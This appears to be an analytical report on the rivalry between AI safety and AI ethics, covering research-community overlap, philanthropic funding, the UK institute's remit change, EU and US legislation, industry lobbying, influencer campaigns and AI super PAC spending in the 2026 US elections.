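Grunewald's figures on grants are more useful here than those on searches and followers, which measure attention rather than resources. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so Ford may have made much of the decision before the warnings spread. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety camp, called each piece of evidence weak. Taken together, the evidence made an immediate collapse in funding for AI ethics unlikely, but it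 was too early to detect a slow decline.

### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how far apart the two fields are in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety and 102 typical of ethics, then had a language model remove papers that belonged to neither field. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both.

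They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection. In 83.1% of these partnerships, both authors belonged to the same category. Chains of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper, so they tend to get the same label automatically. About half of the authors in the map had also used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller warn that a few well-connected people hold the fields together, since the top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so this concentration is mostly a feature of the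 network as a whole.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined what AI ethics and AI safety papers said about each other's field. The study covered 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many from the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

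The model classified 95.4% of the ethics and safety papers as "disengagement". Only 59 papers engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own, while 32 mainly attacked it. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other field, but only 1.5% of them did. Three-quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate snub, but their scores don't measure motive. A paper on how to stop a robot from crashing, for example, has little reason to discuss racial bias in lending. The scoring was also difficult. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and they reached substantial agreement after reading its explanations and changing some of their own scores.

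The same study found that the fields work on several of the same problems, usually with different questions in mind.

| Shared problem | What ethics researchers tend to ask | What safety researchers tend to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a model's decisions | Can someone whom the software rejected get a useful explanation? | What is happening inside the model, and can people monitor and control it? |
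| Benchmarks | Do the tests show whether outcomes are fair? | Do the tests reveal unreliable, dangerous or uncontrollable behaviour? |
| Governance | Who is liable when a system does harm? | Is the system reliable from design to retirement? |
| Training data | Does the data include stolen or abusive material? | How does the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Misuse | Who makes deepfakes to impersonate people? | How do users get round a model's safeguards? |

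Researchers who ignore each other can duplicate or interfere with each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that some methods for making language models less toxic also biased them against marginalised groups. None of the 59 papers that joined the two fields dealt with making models robust against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

But this separation does not show that one field has diverted people or money from the other. Cancer researchers and heart researchers also publish mostly with their own colleagues, and nobody infers that one group has taken the other's funds. To find diversion, a study would have to follow people and money over time, for example by counting doctoral students who planned to work on fairness but chose safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they did not study funding.

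The boundary also depends on what people call "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. On their definition, much of the supposed competition would take place within one field. They point out that labels still influence who receives grants and whom politicians treat as an expert. A government that sets up an "AI safety" body may leave out bias simply because the people it hires don't think of bias as a safety issue.

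### The money

The Star's *Foundations seek to advance AI for good* (August 2023) reported that much of AI-related philanthropy went to "technology for good" or "ethical AI", and that donors had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to ethical AI. By 2026, AI safety received far more money than the best-known coalition concerned with present harms.

Most of the growth comes from Coefficient Giving, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, formerly called Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. Resolution, a new organisation, received $160 million for alignment research.

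The largest effort on the other side is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced in October 2025 that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The table compares the coalition's average yearly budget with the estimates for safety funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for grant seekers and grantmakers.

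| Funder | Main purpose | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety and related catastrophic risks | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | Resilience to AI's dangers, including its effects on young people | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly existential risk from AI | $35 million | $64 million |
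| All 13 safety funders in the bulletin | | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |
| Humanity AI | The public's interests and say in AI | Launched in October | about $100 million |

The totals for the 13 safety funders are sums of the bulletin's rows, and some grants are counted twice because one funder passes money to another. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own because it covers more of the funder's programmes. The OpenAI estimate is especially uncertain because OpenAI's foundation said in June that it was finalising grants but had not published a list of them by 1 November.

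If the figures are taken at face value, safety funders will give about 18 times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI gives in an average year. The true gap between the causes is smaller, because civil rights groups, trade unions, universities and public regulators also work on present harms, and much of their spending never appears in a list of AI grants. In Europe, 18 funders have pledged €10 million to groups that defend the public interest in AI, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. On the other hand, Humanity AI's members count grants from their own budgets towards the $500 million, some of which they may have planned to make anyway.

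Organisations that apply for grants do face this gap. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists the first awards from the coalition's pooled fund, in May 2026. They totalled $8 million, a twentieth of the grant to Resolution, and DAIR and the AI Now Institute each received $500,000. On 10 September Humanity AI (2026) invited applications for another $10 million, for community projects on education, work and the arts. A day earlier Coefficient Giving had begun looking for people to start new safety organisations, a single one of which could receive more than $200 million.

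### Would safety donors have paid for work on present harms?

A large gap is evidence of diversion only if the safety money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, which seems unlikely for the biggest donors. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that most of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving passes through their foundation, and that the largest share so far has gone to global health, including malaria, vitamin A deficiency and clean water. If they stopped worrying about superintelligence, they would more plausibly fund mosquito nets than audits of hiring software. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that expects to give up to $100 million in 2026, also supports animal welfare and work on democracy.

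Even Coefficient Giving's other causes do not seem to have lost money so far. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, at least 50% more than the year before. That implies a total of roughly $670 million in 2024. If the AI safety figures are on the same basis, then everything else grew from about

$670 million − $168 million ≈ $500 million

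in 2024 to about

$1,000 million − $351 million ≈ $650 million

in 2025. The foundation says it is also significantly increasing its grants for global health and farm animals in 2026. Those causes might have grown faster still without the fear of extinction, so there may be some diversion, but it would mostly be from malaria and farm animals rather than from AI bias.

Foundations have also continued to pledge money for work on present harms. Ten of them pledged more than $200 million in November 2023, and the Humanity AI coalition pledged $500 million two years later. The two groups overlap and the first pledge had no timetable, so the sums are not strictly comparable. Still, there is no sign of the large cuts that a wholesale shift to AI safety would have caused.

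Diversion is more plausible when one donor funds both causes from a single budget. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation promised to give away $1 billion within a year. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that this would cover medical research and AI's effects on jobs, the economy and children's mental health. The foundation also funds protection against engineered diseases, cyberattacks and unsafe models. Money it spends on controlling future models cannot also go to helping depressed teenagers who confide in chatbots, and vice versa. Without a full list of grants, outsiders cannot tell which cause is gaining.

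Sometimes a donor to AI safety also starts funding work on more immediate concerns. In June 2026 Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) advertised a call from Coefficient Giving for work on AI's risks and benefits for health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The foundation expected to spend $10–30 million. That is at most 3% of its AI safety budget for the year, but it probably offered the money only because it was thinking about powerful AI.

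Funding for one cause can also draw people away from another without reducing the other's budget. Coefficient Giving encourages the groups it funds to raise salaries so that they can compete for talented staff. A young computer scientist who cares about both bias and extinction may choose to work on extinction if that job pays twice as much. This fits Gebru's complaint that effective altruists' money changed her field, and it may be the most likely form of diversion in research. So far the evidence consists of accounts like hers rather than figures on where people went.

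### Britain's summit and its institute

Lawmaking may also be diverted. In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that they did not want to play down bias or job losses, but that existing international bodies and national governments could deal with these problems better. More than 100 organisations and experts, including trade unions, complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers that AI affected most.

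The complaint was reasonable, because the time delegates spent on runaway AI left less for welfare software. But the summit also drew attention to the subjects it neglected. On its opening day Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave a speech in London about people AI was already harming, and announced the ten foundations' pledge of more than $200 million.

Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at the summit, is the clearest case of an official body dropping work on a present harm. Its early work included testing whether AI models produced biased outputs or helped users with weapons and cyberattacks. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that succeeded Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological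 weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

The British government created an institute because of fears about frontier models, gave it some work on bias, and then removed that work, citing graver dangers. This looks like the diversion critics had predicted. Other regulators still enforce equality and data protection law, but few have the institute's technical staff or its access to unreleased models.

Fear of extinction is not the only explanation for the change. Kyle announced it three days after JD Vance attacked AI regulation at a summit in Paris, where Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the final declaration. Dropping bias and free speech together suggests that ministers wanted to avoid subjects on which the Trump administration was hostile. The following month *Wired* reported that the US government had told scientists working with its AI safety institute to remove "AI safety",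 "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their goals. The administration, which was sceptical of extinction warnings, was cutting work on both kinds of harm.

The British institute's new remit still covered some present harms, including fraud and the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse, and the institute set up a team with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. The change therefore moved its focus from fairness towards security, which is not quite the same as moving from present harms to future ones. This supports the argument that warnings about human survival draw attention away from bias, but only in one institution, and the warnings were probably only part of the cause.

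### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal dealt mainly with present harms. It banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict rules for "high-risk" systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a school place or a welfare benefit.

In 2023, as warnings of extinction spread, legislators added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

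Legislators kept the older rules when they added the new duties. In the same negotiations, they added bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools and on scraping pictures from the internet to build face recognition databases. They also required public bodies to assess the effects of many high-risk systems on people's fundamental rights before using them. This is strong evidence that a legislature can take up catastrophic risk without neglecting discrimination.

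The evidence from after the Act became law is more mixed. Experts drew up a code of practice to help companies meet the duties on systemic risk. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a powerful model had to assess, but in March 2025 the drafters moved it to an optional list. The final code, published that July, requires companies to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide that a particular one does not apply. The change fits the distraction argument, since discrimination came off the mandatory list while catastrophic risks stayed on it.

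In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the rules for many high-risk systems by up to 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027, while leaving the duties on powerful models in force. Protection against biased hiring software would then take effect more than two years after the rules on catastrophic risk. The Commission argued that technical standards were not ready and that companies needed simpler rules to compete. Industry would have had the same reasons to make these economic arguments even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction.

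### American state laws

In 2025, American states passed many more laws on present harms than on frontier models. By July, 38 states had adopted around 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. The two best-known laws on catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, followed later in the year.

In September 2025, California's legislature passed SB 53, on catastrophic risks from AI, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, within days of each other. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to remind users they know are children, every three hours, that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. SB 53 gives the public no comparable right to sue over a catastrophe, so in this respect the law on present harm is stronger. Illinois banned AI therapy without a licensed professional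 in August 2025, and its law against discriminatory AI in hiring took effect in January 2026.

Bills on AI in the workplace have had less success. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but in August 2025 its legislators delayed the start until June 2026.

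Business opposition explains these outcomes better than competition between the two causes does, although a critic could conclude that politicians accept rules about distant catastrophes and reject rules that would cost employers money now. Newsom objected that the California bill was too broad and would burden businesses that used harmless tools, and Colorado's companies complained about costs. A year earlier, Newsom had also vetoed SB 1047, the stronger bill on catastrophic risk. On each subject, he blocked the stricter proposal and signed a law that legislators had made acceptable to much of the industry.

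Congress has done less than the states. In May 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It has passed no comparable law on frontier models.

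## Who pays for each side, and whom do the warnings serve?

Critics who prioritize AI's present harms and accelerationists agree on little else, but both think extinction warnings serve the companies that build AI. The critics call the warnings advertising, and the accelerationists call them an attempt to get rules that would shut out competitors. Both theories can be tested against how AI companies lobby, treat their staff and spend on elections.

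### How warnings could pay

According to the advertising theory, warnings about AI help the companies that make it attract investors, because a product powerful enough to end humanity also sounds like a good investment. The theory is most convincing when the warnings don't lead to costly laws, since they then cost the companies nothing.

Dossier makes the accelerationists' case in its attack on Amodei's plan for a slower pace. It argues that OpenAI and Anthropic got ahead while there were few rules and now want to "pull the ladder up behind them" with rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow. This could happen if a rule costs every company about the same. A hypothetical compliance bill of $10 million is 20% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million a year and 0.1% for one that earns $10 billion. Dossier also objects that the outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would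 come from the same San Francisco circle as the people who proposed them.

| | If warnings are advertising | If warnings are a bid for regulatory capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who should be warning | Executives and staff, as publicly as possible | Executives and lobbyists, mainly to legislators |
| The companies' attitude to binding rules | They oppose or weaken them | They support them |
| Whom the resulting laws burden | Nobody very much | Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models |
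| When warnings should peak | When companies are raising money | When legislators are drafting bills |

### What the companies have done

Most of the largest companies have fought binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future to support candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Meta put $45 million into its own super PAC to fight state AI bills, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Companies that wanted strict laws to protect them from competitors would not pay to prevent those laws. The advertising theory fits this record better, but so does the explanation that businesses generally dislike being regulated.

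Anthropic is the exception, as it tentatively supported the amended SB 1047 and later endorsed other California AI bills, including SB 53. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, doubts that investors would have created Leading the Future if Anthropic had not promoted such laws (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The accusation of regulatory capture is therefore more plausible against Anthropic than against the industry as a whole.

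But SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be poor ways to shut out small competitors, because a start-up with less than $500 million in yearly revenue is exempt from their main duties. Amodei's proposed waiting period might even help companies slightly behind the leader, since they could catch up while the leader waited.

The accusation is stronger when it concerns open-weight models. A law requiring developers to control how people use their models after release would suit companies that mostly sell access through their own servers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but developers who let the public download their models would find it nearly impossible to comply. Yet Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, which have lobbied against such restrictions, are also large companies, and Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models.

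The history of the RAISE Act shows the industry's preferences more clearly. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Leading the Future supported the weakened law that Governor Hochul signed. The group then spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator who had pushed for the stronger version. Companies can capture regulation by weakening a law as well as by turning it against rivals, and extinction warnings don't help them weaken one.

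The advertising theory doesn't fit well with how AI companies treat their staff, since companies that regarded fears about existential risk as good publicity would presumably encourage staff to voice them. The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews on the subject with people from the leading AI companies, most of them former employees. According to the newsletter thezvi, companies, especially Anthropic, discourage current staff from discussing it, mostly through social pressure but sometimes by withholding permission. The newsletter also reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already advancing too quickly.

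This evidence has limits. A company might want its chief executive to deliver the warnings so it can control the wording. Some current employees also speak freely, as Evan Hubinger did, and Anthropic endorsed the employees' July letter.

The timing of the warnings could support the advertising theory. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) noted in June that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei's two essays came shortly before and after Anthropic's filing in October. But the break-in at Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation also explain why he wrote in September. Nvidia and Meta have attracted enormous investment without warning about extinction, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang called such fears "made up".

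Public alarm also harms the companies. thezvi reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, a legal advocacy group sued it, and the Federal Trade Commission began investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic. The break-ins caused these actions more directly than any warning did. Still, an executive who tells the public that AI systems could kill everyone gives regulators and plaintiffs a reason to examine the companies more closely.

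### Sincere, useful and true

Whether the people who give a warning believe it, whether they gain from it and whether it is correct are separate questions. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, and its staff may share that fear, but neither affects how often houses burn down.

A speaker's interest does affect how much anyone should learn from the warning. Suppose a company would issue one nine times out of ten whether or not the danger was real. Hearing it then tells the public nothing. If the company would warn nine times out of ten when the danger was real but only six times out of ten when it was not, the warning should multiply the odds of danger by

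0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5.

A warning that benefits the speaker is still evidence of danger, though weak. After hearing one, someone who had put the danger at 10% should raise that to about 14%. Accelerationists' reassurances are weak evidence of safety for the same reason, since Andreessen and Verdon also profit if people believe them.

Jacob Coxon's case is a fairly good test of sincerity because he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by leaving. The OpenAI shares he kept would lose value if his warning led to a halt, but might gain value if the advertising theory were right. His sacrifice makes it more likely that he believed what he wrote, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will kill everyone by 2030, which depends on what the systems can do.

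A dispute followed over whether Coxon had outside help with publicity. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), a hostile account, repeats a report by the online magazine Pirate Wires that a communications firm called DEY. was trying to book an interview for him on 9 September, the day after his posts. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI. Coxon told Fox News the same day that he had not worked with any third parties. He told the *Washington Post* that no organisation had helped promote his announcement before he posted it, though he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. Neither he nor the firm answered Pirate Wires' questions.

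The email, as RedState describes it, conflicts with his answer to Fox News but does not show that anyone planned the resignation for him. It also fits poorly with the theory that AI companies benefit from his warning, because MIRI wants governments to stop those companies from building their main product.

### The campaigners' donors

Much of the money for warning about AI came from people who got rich in technology. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency, which it sold for about $665 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the institute and is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also led Anthropic's first large investment round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is the largest funder of AI safety, also invested early in Anthropic.

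These investments give accelerationists fair reason to be suspicious. A donor who owns part of Anthropic could gain if public fear led to laws that favored the company. But some groups funded by such donors want a halt or a ban, which would destroy much of the value of those shares. The conflict of interest matters more for groups that want lighter rules of the kind Anthropic supports.

Supporters with less money also give to politicians. When Alex Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress, users of LessWrong urged one another to donate, and many commenters said they had given the legal maximum of $7,000. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that he raised $1.2 million on the first day, apparently the fastest start by any House candidate.

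### Who promoted the backlash?

After Coxon's resignation, many accounts on X began attacking people who warn about AI, calling the warnings a paid influence campaign on behalf of left-wing donors or the AI companies. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), published on 25 September, presents evidence of a similar campaign on the other side. Tyler Johnston used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts and identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or claiming that existing liability laws make new regulation unnecessary. The number of posts in every category rose sharply after the resignation.

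Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the industry or the White House. The group included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast and two advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found frequent attacks from people with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think safety fears are hype.

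His method can show who posted and when, but it cannot easily distinguish a coordinated campaign from many people reacting to the same news. He selected accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample does not show what share of all critics had industry ties. Some of the best-known accounts openly represent their organisations, and an AI investor's opposition to AI regulation is public knowledge.

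Two other investigations looked for hidden payments or identities. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked anonymous accounts to Leading the Future's network. One account, "Doomers are dumb", appeared ten days after the network's advocacy group, Build American AI, filed its founding papers, and began posting about AI around the time the group started campaigning. The timing alone would be weak evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported in November that companies or groups had probably paid more than 80 influencers to share articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". One post was labelled as an advertisement and named Build American AI. That is much firmer evidence of payment, but most of the posts had no such label. Other posts had links to Innovation Council Action. Cybernews' *80+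 influencers paid to promote Nvidia sales in China* notes that nobody has conclusively linked Nvidia itself to the campaigns.

The publisher, Model Republic, has its own side in the dispute because it belongs to The Midas Project, a non-profit that Johnston founded to monitor AI companies and campaign for safer development. According to a fundraising page for *The Midas Project*, the group accepts no direct contributions from the companies it monitors and no money from their leaders. The policy does not exclude their investors, and Longterm Wiki's *Grant to The Midas Project* lists $31,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, with Tallinn as the source. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote AI safety and deserve scepticism too, but his investigation covers only their opponents.

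### The election networks

The 2026 congressional elections drew far larger sums. Leading the Future and Public First each ran one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.

| Network | What it wants | Known donors | Main committees |
|---|---|---|---|
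| Leading the Future | Light national rules that override state laws | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; Greg and Anna Brockman; Joe Lonsdale of Palantir; the investor Ron Conway; Perplexity | Think Big (Democrats), American Mission (Republicans) |
| Public First | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept unless Congress passes comprehensive ones | Anthropic; Dario Amodei; several AI safety researchers; others who are anonymous | Jobs and Democracy (Democrats), Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
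| Guardrails Alliance | To defeat candidates the AI industry backs | Current and former OpenAI staff; John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz | One super PAC |
| Meta's committees | Fewer state restrictions on AI | Meta, joined by Google in California | Several, mostly for state elections |

Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The Los Angeles Times counted $100 million tied to their firm, a total that presumably includes the firm's own money. The Brockmans gave $25 million personally, and OpenAI says it is independent of the network. Greg Brockman's position at OpenAI weakens that distinction, although many of the company's employees plainly disagree with him.

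Public First's money is harder to trace because its parent organisation, a non-profit called Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, former members of Congress from opposite parties, run the non-profit, which had raised $80 million by June. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, and Amodei personally gave $1 million (Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Anthropic stipulated that its donations could not pay for election campaigns, but they can cover the non-profit's other work and so free more of the other donations for elections.

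Early in 2026, Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* that at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors had reached Public First's super PACs through the non-profit. Leading the Future disclosed all the donors to its super PACs, but Build American AI does not disclose its donors. The anonymous donations are embarrassing for Public First, which calls for AI companies to be accountable and transparent. Public First's named donors included Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, a Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 to counter the industry's spending.

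The two networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both accept some regulation and want to protect children online. Carson would even accept federal pre-emption as part of a comprehensive law. AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026) reported that in the March primaries both networks opposed progressive candidates who wanted relatively heavy regulation. This is some of the best evidence for critics who think Anthropic prefers rules it can accept. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrors the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

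Some opponents of money in politics still prefer one network to the other. Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress Action told The New Republic that none of these PACs should exist, but that he was glad some of the money supported regulation (*Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*).

### The fight over Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose Bores, a New York state assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, as its first target. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan district so Democratic that the winner of the party's June primary was almost certain to take the seat. Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores had not been close to the lead and that the attack raised his profile. Bores used the attack as proof that the industry feared him. He told NOTUS that $100 million was like a venture capital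 investment for the group's donors, because friendlier laws could be worth trillions.

Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Three other AI groups spent nearly $19 million to support him. Most of that came from Public First, while Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives had founded that month, spent $285,000. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%.

Neither network got quite what it had paid for. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores, and told the two companies in his victory speech that he would not "be taking my cues from either of you". The networks' money may not have decided the result, since observers had expected Lasher to win and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him. Kovacevich argued that the networks were also addressing other politicians. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show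 them that regulating AI without the industry's agreement would hurt them politically, while Public First wanted them to know they would have help.

The victory hurt Leading the Future's standing with its own supporters. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

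### Why the win rates mislead

Bloomberg reported after the election, in a story NDTV Profit carried, that 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported (85%) had won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates had won 10 of 17 (59%), which makes Leading the Future look far more effective.

A win rate mostly reflects which candidates a network chose. Suppose that candidates in safe seats win 97% of the time and those in close races win half the time, whatever anyone spends. A network that backed 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races would then expect

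(40 × 0.97) + (8 × 0.5) ≈ 43 winners out of 48.

One that backed 3 safe candidates and 14 in close races would expect

(3 × 0.97) + (14 × 0.5) ≈ 10 winners out of 17.

The mix of seats here is invented, but it produces almost exactly the real results from spending that changed no votes at all.

In the Texas primaries in March, American Mission spent about $750,000 on Chris Gober and $510,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who both had Donald Trump's endorsement and won easily. Public First backed three candidates there who all went to run-offs, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*. Public First also spent $1.62 million on Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly survived a challenge from a progressive. In Transformer's view, Leading the Future was backing candidates who were sure to win so that it would look powerful, while Public First was spending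 where it might affect the outcome.

By July the networks had almost equal records in primaries. Leading the Future's candidates had won 25 of 26 contests, and Public First's had won 10 of 11, losing only Bores's race. The gap opened later, partly because Public First had promised in July to spend $15 million helping a dozen Republicans, and Democrats then won in a landslide. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost.

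Leading the Future's candidates did badly in close races. Its largest general-election spending was on the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs tied to the network spent $4.8 million there backing Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". American Mission also spent more than $500,000 each on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites *WIRED*'s finding that most of the network's candidates in competitive races lost, but that most of its money had gone to expected winners.

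A fairer test would look at races where the networks took opposite sides. Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted. In Florida, Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz in his Democratic primary, and Public First's Republican committee spent nearly $1.6 million on Scott Singer's primary campaign. Moskowitz then beat Singer. In Illinois, Leading the Future spent over $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., Public First spent about as much against him, and he lost. The results favored Leading the Future two to one, but three races are far too few to show which network spent its money better.

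Guardrails Alliance had a good record in a few races. It spent at least $1 million opposing Flint and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, and both lost. It also gave $300,000 in support of Gomez's opponent, Angela Gonzales-Torres, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### How much each side spent

Published totals for this spending range from about $62 million to $117 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* gives CNBC's figures from official filings. UA.News' *Independent groups spent $3.1 billion on US congressional elections* gives figures from the tracker PaidForPolitics.

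| Count | What it covers | For lighter rules | For stricter rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaidForPolitics, end of October | Spending for or against candidates | $36 million | $25.6 million | about $62 million |
| CNBC, to 20 October | Spending for or against federal candidates | about $34 million | $39 million | $78.5 million |
| Tech Influence Watch, after the election | 68 House and Senate seats | | | $79 million |
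| Bloomberg, after the election | What the two main networks spent on the midterms | at least $54 million | over $63 million | over $117 million |

The two sides in CNBC's count add up to only $73 million, so roughly $5.5 million of its total probably came from groups it did not place on either side. The total is still close to the one from Tech Influence Watch, which White runs. PaidForPolitics may have included fewer of the groups that want stricter rules. Bloomberg's total is higher, probably because it covers more than advertisements for or against federal candidates. Its figure for Public First comes from the group itself, which had, for example, transferred $3 million to another committee supporting Scott Wiener.

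The Bores race has a similar discrepancy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counted $21.3 million from the two main networks, while Rogelberg's headline figure was $27 million, which also includes other groups that supported Bores. Sledge's total fits an estimate of $13 million for Public First's share, though others put that share at $15 million.

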